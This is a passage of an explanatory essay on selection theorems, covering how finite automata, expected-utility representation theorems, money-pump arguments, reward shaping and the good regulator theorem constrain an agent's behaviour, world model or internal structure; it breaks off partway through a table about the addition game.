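# What selection theorems fix about an agent: its behaviour, its model of the world, or its physical structure

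## What does it mean to say that two agents have the same internal structure?

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about what an agent must be like if it does well in some class of environments, or if no rival can outdo it. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions in response, such as an animal, a trader in a market or a trained neural network. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses. It is usually far easier to watch a policy at work than to find out what goes on inside the agent, so a theorem that let us infer an agent's internal structure from its good performance would be valuable. Much of the interest comes from people who want to know what is inside AI systems.

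The term "selection theorem" is recent, though some of the theorems are decades old. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), introduced it as the title of a research programme. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) defines a selection theorem as a result about which agent "type signatures" a selection process will favour in some broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, the training of a machine-learning model, or a market that bankrupts bad traders. The theorem may leave out the process and only describe the best strategies, or show that every strategy of another kind loses to some rival. Applying such a theorem to the agents a process actually produces requires the further assumption that the process can find the better strategies.

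In programming, a function's "type signature" is the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it returns. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), a summary of Wentworth's ideas, notes that "add 1" and "multiply by 2" have the same type signature because both turn a number into a number. The summary also describes an imaginary cleaning robot that polishes a floor, then prefers it unpolished, strips the polish, and starts again. In a comment on the post, Wentworth attributed this loop to the type signature of the robot's goal. A robot without this fault might have a goal that assigns a number to each state of the room, and act to raise that number. The looping robot's goal may instead turn each state directly into an action or a preferred next state, which allows its preferences to run in a circle.

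Wentworth splits the type signature of a whole agent into three parts. Representation covers the agent's components and the mathematical objects that stand for them, such as a probability distribution. Interfaces cover what passes between the components, and between them and the world. Embedding is how this abstract description relates to the physical system that runs it.

The theorems differ most in their embedding. According to coherence theorems, an agent with no self-defeating pattern of bets maximises expected utility, meaning it weighs each outcome's value by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Wentworth lists their embedding as "behavioral equivalence", meaning that the agent acts as a maximiser would. In a follow-up, *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), he lists the same embedding for the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that wealth grows fastest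 in the long run. But for his own repair of the good regulator theorem, he claims that the agent's model is "isomorphic" to a particular probability distribution. This much stronger claim is about the agent's internal structure.

### One task, three machines

An equivalence relation is a rule for counting things as the same. Each thing must count as the same as itself. If A is the same as B, then B must be the same as A, and if B is also the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Any such rule sorts things into non-overlapping groups called equivalence classes. For example, "has as many sides as" sorts polygons into triangles, quadrilaterals and so on. An invariant is a property that every member of a class shares. Having four sides is an invariant of the quadrilaterals, but having a particular area is not.

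Suppose a machine reads 0s and 1s one at a time and, after each, outputs whether the number of 1s so far is even. Such a machine is called a finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the start, a rule that gives the next state for each state and input symbol, and an output for each state. Here are three ways to build it.

The smallest version has two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. A more wasteful version counts the 1s modulo 4 and reports "even" at 0 and 2. The last version is a lookup tree, which does no counting. It has a separate state for every string of up to three symbols, and each state stores the right output. Including the state for the empty string, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 states.

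| Machine | States | Correct on strings of up to 3 symbols | Correct on longer strings | States that correspond to "even" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state | 2 | yes | yes | 1 |
| Four-state | 4 | yes | yes | 2 |
| Lookup tree | 15 | yes | no | 8 |

A homomorphism is a map from one system to another that preserves stated relations or dynamics but may merge distinct states. For example, one homomorphism from the four-state machine to the two-state machine sends counts 0 and 2 to "even" and counts 1 and 3 to "odd". It sends the start state to the start state and preserves every state's output. Feeding in a symbol and then applying the map gives the same state as applying the map and then feeding in the symbol. The tree maps onto the two-state machine in the same way, with eight states going to "even" and seven to "odd", but the match covers only the steps that the tree has, since the states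 for its eight longest strings have no outgoing transitions.

There is no homomorphism from the two-state machine back to the four-state one. Two 1s return the two-state machine to the state it started in, but they take the four-state machine from count 0 to count 2, and a map cannot send "even" to both. An isomorphism is a homomorphism that can be reversed, so it merges no states and only relabels them. No two of the three machines are isomorphic, because they have different numbers of states.

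### Behaviour, model, mechanism

Whether the three machines have "the same structure" depends, then, on what one agrees to ignore.

On a behavioural reading, a theorem fixes only how the agent responds to inputs. This is the coarsest reading, and it puts all three machines in one class when the inputs are strings of up to three symbols. If a fourth symbol is allowed, the tree no longer belongs to that class. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes the general point that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to draw distinctions that its goals never test.

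On a model reading, a theorem fixes the agent's internal states, either up to a homomorphism or up to a relabelling. The homomorphism version is much weaker, and for the even-number task it follows from correct behaviour alone. Each state has a single output, so in a machine that is always right, a string with an even number of 1s can never lead to the same state as a string with an odd number. If each state is labelled "even" or "odd" according to the strings that lead to it, the labels change exactly as the states of the two-state machine do. So if a machine gets every string right, its state always shows whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The state may also carry other information, as it does in the four-state machine, and a theorem up to relabelling would settle whether it does.

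On the physical reading, which is the finest, two agents have the same internal structure only if they share the same parts and mechanism, such as weights, neurons and circuits. Suppose two people each build the two-state machine from a single switch, and one uses "up" to represent even while the other uses it to represent odd. The machines are isomorphic, but after the same input their switches point in opposite directions. Neural networks can likewise differ physically in many ways while running the same algorithm. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) observe in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* that swapping the order of a network's neurons doesn't change its algorithm, so they call the list of the network's parameters a complete but poor description of it.

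### Why a theorem predicts only invariants

A theorem stated up to an equivalence relation establishes that the agent belongs to a certain class. The agent therefore has any property shared by every member of that class. If only some members have a property, the theorem holds whether or not the agent has it, and gives no reason to expect either case. For example, agents that behave correctly on three symbols may have 2, 4 or 15 states, and may behave differently at the fourth symbol. If agents are instead equivalent up to relabelling, the number of states is fixed but the position of the switch is not.

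Predicting more requires a premise that shrinks the class. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) treats the lookup table as the obvious case to exclude, since any policy that performs well could have a version that merely lists an action for every sequence of observations. He suggests excluding it by limiting description length, which is roughly the size of the program needed to write the policy down, or by requiring robustness, because a finite table fails when environments produce sequences it doesn't list. The even-number tree illustrates both. For strings of up to *n* symbols it needs 2^(*n*+1) − 1 states, which is 2,047 for ten symbols and more than two million for twenty, while the two-state machine needs only two states for strings of any length.

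*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* uses the limit on length as a test. It calculates the size of the smallest table, under the best possible compression, that could reproduce a given set of inputs and outputs. If the program in a black box is shorter than that, the box does not contain a lookup table. It may still contain a wrong function that has agreed with the right one on every input so far. A commenter objected that whether the box contains a table almost never matters as much as which algorithm it runs. That seems right but incomplete. A length limit generous enough for ordinary programs would allow both the two-state and the four-state machine, but the author replied that some structural differences show up in behaviour once inputs leave the tested range, as the tree's does at its fourth symbol.

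Training can also narrow the class. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a 100-unit recurrent network, which carries a vector of activations from each symbol to the next, on the even-number task, using every string of up to ten symbols. At each pass through the data, they extracted an automaton from the network, treating two strings as the same state if they produced the same activations. The automaton first grew into a complete tree. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until the automaton was finite and the network gave correct outputs for strings of every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols. In all 103,460 pairs of states that merged, both states gave the same later outputs.

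The merging depended on enough data and small enough starting weights. Without them, the network kept its tree, fitted the training strings perfectly, and did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols. So networks with different internal structures can perform equally well on the training range and very differently outside it. Even the successful network had many more than two states. It became the two-state machine only after the researchers ran a standard procedure that merges states if they give the same outputs for all later inputs. A prediction of the two-state machine would therefore have been correct for this network up to homomorphism, but not up to relabelling. It is less certain how far the finding generalises. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging in the hidden activations, only in the attention pattern.

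The number of states in a network also depends on the rule for telling states apart. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) merge two states only if their activations are similar and the merged automaton still matches the network's behaviour on the training set. A rule based on behaviour alone would merge more states.

### "Some agent has it", "every agent has it", "every agent can be described as having it"

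It can also be unclear how many agents a result covers, and in what sense. "Optimal agents have a world model" could be a claim about the agents' behaviour, their model of the world, or their physical structure, and writers easily confuse these claims.

It is usually easiest to show that some optimal agent has a structure, because one example is enough. Nayebi notes that the classical results on control under uncertainty are of this kind. They show that an optimal controller *can* work from belief states, which are probabilities over the hidden states of the environment, but leave open whether it must. Similarly, some correct even-number machine has exactly two states, but we can't infer from this how many states another correct machine has.

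A theorem can show that every optimal agent can be described as having a certain structure without showing that every such agent contains it. Wentworth drew this contrast in *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (2019). A logical inductor assigns prices, read as probabilities, to mathematical statements so that no reasonably fast trading program can exploit them. The paper that introduced the idea built one by simulating a market that contains every such trader. Wentworth proved that some market of this kind reproduces the prices of *any* logical inductor. His proof takes the traders and adds one more participant, who always holds the opposite of their combined position. Because the traders cannot exploit the prices, the extra participant's losses are limited, and a finite budget covers them. The inductor's code need not contain this participant, and Wentworth warns that simulating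 such a market is not the only way to implement an inductor.

To justify opening up an agent to look for the structure, we would need to know that every optimal agent has it. In the even-number task, not every correct machine has exactly two states, since the four-state machine is also correct. But the correct machines with the fewest possible states all have two, and by a classical theorem they are identical up to relabelling.

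Wentworth wants a theorem of this last kind. Altair traces the question to Scott Garrabrant, who asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, offered $5,000 for a proof or disproof, and Wentworth (2022) then set out what he would accept, in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. The theorem should show that a system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process as separable subsystems. The search process, for instance, takes in a goal and returns a plan, and no other useful information crosses its boundary. He wrote that showing only behavioural equivalence "gets no credit", and he named the standard coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem as results that do only that.

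Alex Flint replied in the comments with a way to construct agents that lack the structure. An agent that first models the world and then plans is replaced with one that starts from an arbitrary plan and repeatedly adjusts it. In each round, the new agent samples a batch of candidate world models, scores each by how well it models the world, and adjusts the plan to suit each model in proportion to its score. Flint argued that with enough rounds this agent should arrive at the plan the first agent would have chosen, though generally with more computation, and that its memory never holds a model representing its overall beliefs. His argument is a sketch that relies on known convergence results, but if it holds, no theorem based only on an agent's results can establish that every optimal agent keeps a separate world model. Flint thought the interesting thing to prove would be that the most computationally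 efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate. Like Altair's limit on description length, this would require a premise about the agent's internals, because its actions alone don't show how much computation went into choosing them.

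## What do coherence arguments fix about an agent's beliefs and goals?

Coherence arguments aim to show that an agent that avoids defeating itself will maximise expected utility. They rest on representation theorems, which prove that if a pattern of choices obeys certain axioms, some set of numbers reproduces every choice in it. A representation theorem normally includes a uniqueness clause, which states how those numbers can change without changing any choice. The clause treats all sets of numbers related by such changes as equivalent, so the theorem can predict only what those sets have in common.

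### Utility on an arbitrary scale

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known representation theorem in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, whose outcomes have known probabilities, and it assumes four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks B between A and C, it is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion never changes which of the two the agent prefers.

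If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Another function *v* describes the same preferences exactly when it is a positive affine transformation of *u*, meaning *v* = *au* + *b* for some positive number *a* and some number *b*.

Suppose an agent's utilities for the worst, middle and best outcomes are 0, 0.3 and 1. Multiplying them by 10 and adding 5 gives 5, 8 and 15, which represent the same preferences. On either scale, the agent is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst. Utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 would rank the outcomes in the same order but represent different preferences, because the agent would be indifferent only if the gamble had a 50% chance of the best outcome.

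The agent's choices therefore fix the ratios between differences in utility. On both scales, the gap between the worst and middle outcomes is 0.3 times the gap between the worst and best. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, and so is whether a given outcome has positive or negative utility. On the second scale the best outcome has three times the utility of the worst, but no choice the agent makes could confirm or refute that.

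### Beliefs that trade off against utilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived them from choices as well. His agent chooses between acts, and each act has a consequence in every possible state of the world, such as rain or dry weather. If the agent's choices satisfy Savage's axioms, it ranks each act *f* by

*p*(*s*₁)·*u*(*f*(*s*₁)) + … + *p*(*s*ₙ)·*u*(*f*(*s*ₙ)),

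where *f*(*s*) is the consequence of the act in state *s*, *p* is a probability and *u* is a utility. The uniqueness clause allows *u* to undergo a positive affine change but allows only one *p*.

As Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, the clause compares only descriptions in which a consequence has the same utility in every state, so it doesn't show that choices alone fix an agent's exact beliefs. Without that restriction, we can replace the probabilities *p* with any other probabilities *q* that leave no state at zero, and multiply the utilities in each state by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*). The *q*(*s*) cancels, so every act keeps its expected utility and every choice stays the same.

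For example, take an agent whose beliefs in rain and dry weather are (0.5, 0.5). We can replace them with (0.8, 0.2) if we multiply utilities in rain by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and utilities in dry weather by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Here is what happens to two acts, A and B:

| | Original description | Rescaled description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain, dry | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Utility of A in rain, dry | 10, 0 | 6.25, 0 |
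| Utility of B in rain, dry | 4, 7 | 2.5, 17.5 |
| Expected utility of A | 5 | 5 |
| Expected utility of B | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The agent chooses B under both descriptions. In the original, it thinks rain is as likely as not. In the rescaled description, it is fairly confident of rain but cares four times as much as before about what happens if the weather is dry.

Baccelli gives a case with two currencies in which neither description is obviously the natural one, whereas the second description above may look contrived. Suppose a dollar will be worth one euro if some event happens and half a euro if it doesn't. Suppose also that an agent values money in proportion to the amount, and is indifferent between winning $100 if the event happens and winning $100 if it doesn't. The agent's choices fit both the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to it in either case and the assumption that a euro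 is. On the first assumption, its probability for the event is 1/2. On the second, its probability is 1/3, because it is indifferent between €100 if the event happens and €50 if it doesn't.

Savage included axioms to keep utility from varying with the state, but they exclude only some of the ways it can vary. They rule out an agent who ranks an umbrella above a sunhat in rain and below it in sunshine, but not one who ranks everything the same way in both kinds of weather and cares more about getting the better option in one of them. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that the assumption behind the unique probabilities has no behavioural content. Even if an agent has numerical beliefs, its preferences among Savage's acts can't show whether those beliefs match the probabilities he derives.

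These choices fix the product of probability and utility in each state, up to a common unit and a constant added in each state. A program could store only those products, with no separate record of the probability of rain or the utility of getting wet. Likewise, an agent that ignores the consequences of its acts in some state may think that state impossible, or may not care which consequence it gets there.

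Richer choices can separate beliefs from utilities. Suppose the agent can seed the clouds, which raises its probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.6. The factors that rescaled (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) would turn (0.6, 0.4) into (0.96, 0.16). These add up to 1.12, so they aren't probabilities. The agent's choices about whether to seed the clouds can therefore rule out the rescaled description. According to Baccelli, the prevailing view among decision theorists is that choices reveal beliefs only if the agent can influence which state occurs. He rejects this and argues that, under certain assumptions, choices can identify beliefs without such influence. He also argues that theories that depart from expected utility are less exposed to the problem.

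The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, building on mathematics by Ethan Bolker, developed a theory that doesn't separate acts, states and consequences. The agent gives every proposition both a probability *P* and a desirability *V*. The Jeffrey–Bolker theorem fixes these less tightly than Savage's theorem fixes probability and utility. If we set the zero of desirability at the agent's overall expectation, then besides changing the unit, we can replace *P* with *P*(1 + *cV*) and *V* with *V*/(1 + *cV*) without changing the preferences they represent, for any number *c* that keeps 1 + *cV* positive. Suppose rain and dry weather each have probability 0.5, with desirabilities 1 and −1. Setting *c* to 0.6 changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 and the desirabilities to 0.625 and −2.5.

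The numbers match the earlier example, but the probabilities can vary less. The factor depends on how desirable a proposition is, so two equally desirable propositions keep their relative probabilities. If desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, *c* must be zero and the probabilities are unique.

### Does the representation describe a mind?

So far the rival descriptions have all used probabilities and expected utilities. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. In his example, the agent's belief in an event is 9*p* + 1 instead of *p*, so a probability of 0.5 becomes 5.5. To evaluate an act, the agent multiplies its belief in each state by the act's utility in that state, subtracts that utility, and adds up the results. Act A in the table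 scores 45 and act B scores 49.5, which are nine times their expected utilities, so the agent still chooses B. To conclude that the agent's beliefs are probabilities, we have to assume that it follows the expected utility rule, because its preferences fit Zynda's rule equally well.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that an agent may not have any of the beliefs and utilities that represent its choices. For example, one can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it is a machine. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain course of action would do it, yet he still prefers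 the course that keeps her safe. A representation theorem takes only preferences as input, so it assigns him the same beliefs and utilities as before, though they no longer describe his state of mind. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise notes that these theorems don't show that the probabilities they construct are the agent's degrees of belief.

Closing the gap requires a further assumption that connects the numbers to the mind. Meacham and Weisberg argue that no such assumption works. If it is an empirical claim about people, the evidence is against it. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer, and experiments have found that people reliably violate the axioms. They argue that claiming only that expected utility is a good approximation doesn't help much, because rival theories predict human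 choices better. If the assumption is instead a definition of "belief" and "utility", then people who violate the axioms have neither. Anyone who has them automatically maximises expected utility, so the advice to maximise it is empty.

Some philosophers, known as constructivists, accept the definition and deny that anything is missing. They hold that an agent's beliefs and desires are whatever best represents its choices. Patrick Maher, for instance, called attributions of probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". A constructivist can reply that the story about Holmes is impossible, since he can't have Moriarty's desires while choosing exactly as Holmes would. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this reply assumes a connection between belief, desire and preference that the theorem doesn't supply.

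The constructivist position is consistent, but it means the theorem can't help anyone predict what is inside an agent. On this view, a table that lists the right choice for every set of options has a utility function, just as a system that computes utilities does.

Realists, who hold that beliefs are real psychological states that help cause preferences, still have to decide which descriptions are rivals and which are the same description in different units. A recent draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, proposes a test. Two theories of choice have the same structure if one rule can translate the beliefs of one theory into those of the other, and a separate rule can translate the utilities, without changing any preference. Each rule may use only the number it is translating. Zynda's example passes because a belief of 0.5 always becomes 5.5 and utilities stay the same. The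 state-dependent example fails because a utility of 10 becomes 6.25 in rain and 25 in dry weather, so the translation depends on the weather as well as the number.

The draft also considers agents whose attitude to risk distorts their beliefs before those beliefs affect choice. For instance, an agent might believe every event to degree *p*² and have a risk attitude that takes the square root. It would make the same choices as an ordinary agent with belief *p*, but it has an extra psychological ingredient. The views that the draft distinguishes draw the line in different places:

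| View | Descriptions that count as the same as the ordinary one |
|---|---|
| Numerical realism | only the ordinary one |
| Scalar realism | also beliefs multiplied by a constant |
| Structural realism | also Zynda's beliefs, and beliefs that combine by multiplication instead of addition |
| Constructivism | also the risk-distorted and state-dependent descriptions |

The draft defends structural realism. If that view is right, classifying agents by their preferences alone groups together agents with different psychologies. The test doesn't show which of these psychologies a given agent has, or that it has any of them, because the draft assumes that beliefs exist independently of preferences.

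### From axioms to selection

A representation theorem applies only to agents that satisfy its axioms, and it doesn't explain why selection would produce such agents. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny for any trade it prefers. If it starts with C, it will swap C for B, B for A, and A for C, paying a penny each time. It then holds C again and has lost three pennies. A process that favours richer agents should therefore remove agents with circular preferences.

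This reasoning works only in certain environments. According to *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a simple coherence theorem has to assume that there is a measurable resource, such as money, and that selection favours agents that gain more of it. It also has to assume that the agents' actions are bets, which may use up some of the resource and return an amount that depends on the state of the world. Financial markets fit these assumptions fairly well. Biology fits them less well, because reproductive fitness is a useful label but not a physical quantity that organisms can stake on a bet.

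The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more basic objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argues that no theorem shows that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than some available alternative. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems as showing this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but it makes no claim about dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments do concern dominated strategies, but Thornley doesn't count them as theorems because they depend on substantive assumptions that might be false.

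Thornley's main target is completeness. Imagine an agent that can't rank a seaside holiday against a mountain holiday. It isn't indifferent between them, because a $10 discount on either one wouldn't make it prefer that one. The agent might swap the seaside holiday for the mountain holiday, then swap that for the same seaside holiday at $10 more. It has no preference against either swap, but it ends up worse off than it started. It can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the cheaper seaside holiday, it would refuse the more expensive one. This rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, which stay incomplete.

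According to *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post about Johan Gustafsson's book of that name, his money pumps against other violations, such as intransitive preferences, also require complete preferences. The post adds that some proposals for AI systems that accept being shut down rely on agents with incomplete preferences.

One reply to Thornley was to supply the missing assumption that a trader can swap the agent's goods in either direction whenever the agent has no preference between them. Incomplete preferences can then be exploited, and adding this to known results yields a coherence theorem after all. But an agent that follows the rule above doesn't accept every such swap, so the reply assumes what Thornley denies. Another reply was that following the rule amounts to changing preferences. Once the agent has given up the cheaper seaside holiday, it always keeps the mountain holiday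 when offered the more expensive seaside holiday, and an observer would see the same choices if it had come to prefer the mountains. Whether these are two different agents depends on whether a preference is more than a pattern of choice, which is also the question that divides realists from constructivists.

Thornley seems right that no theorem proves, without further assumptions, that an agent that avoids losses must maximise expected utility. The critics are right that suitable assumptions can be stated, but whether a selection process meets them has to be checked case by case. Even when it does, the theorems show only that the agent can be represented as an expected utility maximiser, and their uniqueness clauses allow more than one such representation.

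### Several utility functions in one agent

An agent that remembers what it has turned down has an internal state, and its choices depend on that state as well as on the options. Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that such an agent can naturally be described as a committee of utility functions that accepts a trade only if at least one member gains and no member loses.

One committee member ranks the cheap seaside holiday first, the expensive seaside holiday second and the mountain holiday last. The other ranks the mountain holiday first, then the cheap seaside holiday, then the expensive one. Together they will swap the expensive seaside holiday for the cheap one, and they veto every other trade. No sequence of offers can leave either member worse off. The committee keeps whichever of the mountain and cheap seaside holidays it starts with, so its final choice depends on what it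 already holds. No single utility function over the three holidays reproduces this behaviour. Because the committee won't swap the mountain and cheap seaside holidays in either direction, the function would have to give them equal utility. But an agent with that function would swap the expensive seaside holiday for the mountain holiday, which the committee refuses to do.

Wentworth's main example was a financial market. A market is hard to exploit, yet economists have long known that it need not behave like a single trader with one utility function. Its internal state includes how wealth is distributed among the traders, which nobody can bet on. Wentworth proved his result for choices without uncertainty and only conjectured the version with probabilities.

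The committee is a representation too, and the agent's choices don't determine how many members it has. We could add a third member who ranks the cheap seaside holiday first, the mountains second and the expensive seaside holiday last. The committee would still accept the one trade it accepted before and refuse all the others. A program that stored a list of acceptable trades would make the same choices without containing any utility functions.

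If the members can bargain before they know which trades will come up, they may do better than a simple veto allows. Suppose one trade would raise the first member's utility by 10 units and lower the second's by 1, another would do the reverse, and each is equally likely to be offered. If each member has a veto, the committee refuses both trades. If the members agree in advance to accept either one, each gains 4.5 units on average, and the committee acts like a single agent that maximises the sum of their utilities. Selection might therefore push a committee towards a single utility function, if its members can make and keep such agreements.

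### Rewards in sequential tasks

Many agents, including those trained by reinforcement learning, face a sequence of decisions instead of a single choice. Their goals usually take the form of a reward function, which gives a number for each step from one state to the next. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, with a reward *t* steps in the future multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

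Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that one can change the rewards a great deal without changing which policies are best. Their method, potential shaping, assigns any number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to each state *s* and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for every step from *s* to *s′*, where γ is the discount factor. Along any path, the potential added on arriving in a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added reward that depends on the step but doesn't have this form changes the best policy for some environment and some original reward.

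Consider an agent in a corridor with a start, a middle and a goal. At each step it can wait or move. Entering the goal earns it a reward of 1 and ends the task. Let γ be 0.9, and let the start, middle and goal have potentials of 2, 5 and 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the start | 0 | −0.2 |
| Start to middle | 0 | 2.5 |
| Middle to goal | 1 | −4 |

With the original rewards, walking straight to the goal is worth 0.9 and waiting forever is worth 0. With the shaped rewards, walking is worth 2.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −1.1 and waiting is worth −2. Walking is better by 0.9 in both cases, but someone who found the shaped rewards inside the agent might well conclude that it liked the middle of the corridor and hated the goal.

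In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out how far different kinds of evidence narrow down an agent's reward function. An agent's best policy alone is compatible with more reward functions than potential shaping can produce, because it doesn't show how much worse the other actions are. For example, multiplying all the rewards by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged. An agent that makes mistakes in a known way, choosing actions less often the worse they are, reveals more, because the frequency of each mistake shows how bad the agent takes it to be. Its choices still don't distinguish a reward function from its shaped versions, or from one that differs only in how it divides the same expected reward among an action's possible results.

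Someone who searches a trained system for one particular list of rewards could miss a shaped version that guides the agent equally well, so failing to find that list wouldn't show that the system stores no utility function. A better target is a quantity that shaping doesn't change, such as how much worse an action is than the best action available in the same state. In the corridor, waiting one step at the start is 0.09 worse than walking to the goal immediately, with either set of rewards. For one-off gambles, the corresponding target is a ratio of utility differences.

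The agent may not store even these quantities. An agent with the two instructions "at the start, move to the middle" and "in the middle, move to the goal" behaves perfectly in this corridor without storing any rewards or values. Blocking the corridor and opening a side passage could expose the difference. An agent that plans from a stored reward can find the new route once it learns of the change, while the agent with two instructions keeps walking into the barrier. Finding the new route would be evidence that the agent represents its goal in some form, but it wouldn't show whether the agent uses the original or the shaped reward, since both would lead it down the side passage.

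## What does the good regulator theorem fix?

The good regulator theorem is more ambitious than coherence arguments, which describe an agent's choices. It is meant to show that any agent that controls its surroundings well must model them. Conant and Ashby (1970) presented it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* as a proof that a regulator must make a model, whether it is an airport control tower or a brain. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and hoped to give neuroscience a theoretical foundation. They wrote that anyone who accepted the theorem could no longer question whether the brain models its environment.

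*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) lists papers in psychology, neuroscience and robotics that cite the theorem to support the view that good agents need internal models. The mathematics supports much less, mostly because of what Conant and Ashby meant by "model".

### Disturbances, regulators and outcomes

Conant and Ashby illustrate regulation with a hunter who shoots at a pheasant. The disturbances (D) include the angle of the bird's flight, the wind and the light. The system (S) is everything about the bird and the gun that lies outside the hunter's brain, and the regulator (R) consists of the relevant variables inside it. Disturbances affect both the system and the regulator, which together determine the outcome (Z). An outcome is good if the shot hits the bird. On this account, a regulator is good if it secures a good outcome whatever the disturbance.

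The proof uses a different standard of success. It counts a regulator as optimal if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(Z) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *z*. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs, 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely, and about 1.58 bits if three are. Conant and Ashby preferred this measure because it works even for outcomes that have no numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

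Low-entropy outcomes are predictable but not necessarily good. In the comments on Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), one commenter imagined a town whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that fights the garbage succeeds only sometimes, while one that does nothing gets filthy streets every time, so doing nothing minimises entropy. Another commenter replied that "good" here means good at keeping outcomes regular, and that Conant and Ashby never claimed otherwise. Thobani mentions a more sympathetic interpretation, that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was confining outcomes to a narrow range, and that where to put the range was a matter of choice.

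The theorem also fits some kinds of control better than others. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to errors from those that respond to the causes of errors. If a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes its muscles and liver generate more heat. But if icy air blows past the cow, its skin senses the cold and its body starts warming before its blood has cooled. A regulator that responds only to errors can't reduce the entropy to zero, because an error has to occur before it can act. Conant and Ashby were thinking mainly of regulators that respond to causes, though they held that the theorem covers both kinds. Wentworth commented that the theorem's content is trivial for feedback control, which responds to errors.

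### The proof

A small game, which I'll call the addition game, makes the proof easier to follow. The system is in state 0, 1 or 2, with equal probability. The regulator learns the state and takes action 0, 1 or 2. The outcome is the remainder when the sum of the state and the action is divided by 3, so state 2 and action 2 give outcome 1.

A regulator's policy is a set of probabilities *p*(*r*|*s*), one for each action *r* in each state *s*. Suppose that in some state the policy randomises between two actions that lead to different outcomes. Then changing the policy in that state alone can lower the entropy. If one of the two outcomes is more likely overall, the regulator can take the action that leads to it more often and the other less often. If they are equally likely, a shift in either direction works. The shift makes the two outcomes' probabilities more unequal without changing the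 others, which always reduces entropy because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities. So an optimal regulator may randomise between actions in a given state only if those actions all lead to the same outcome.

For instance, suppose a regulator in the addition game always produces outcome 0 in states 0 and 1. In state 2 it tosses a coin between action 1, which gives outcome 0, and action 2, which gives outcome 1. Outcome 0 then has probability 5/6 and outcome 1 has probability 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always takes action 1 in state 2 instead, the entropy falls to zero.

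The rest of the proof relies on simplicity. If several actions lead to the same outcome in some state, the regulator can settle on any one of them without changing the entropy. Doing this in every state leaves a policy with no randomness, which Conant and Ashby call the simplest. This policy is a function *h* from system states to actions, and that is all the theorem establishes. They call the regulator a model of the system in the sense that its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping *h*".

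For brevity, the proof assumes that all optimal regulators produce the same probabilities of outcomes. The addition game violates this assumption, since one optimal regulator always produces outcome 0 and another always produces outcome 1. The argument still holds because it improves a single policy without comparing it to any other optimal one.

### Two games, seven regulators

In the addition game, exactly three regulators reduce the entropy to zero, one for each outcome they might hold constant:

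| Constant outcome | Action in state 0 | Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 |
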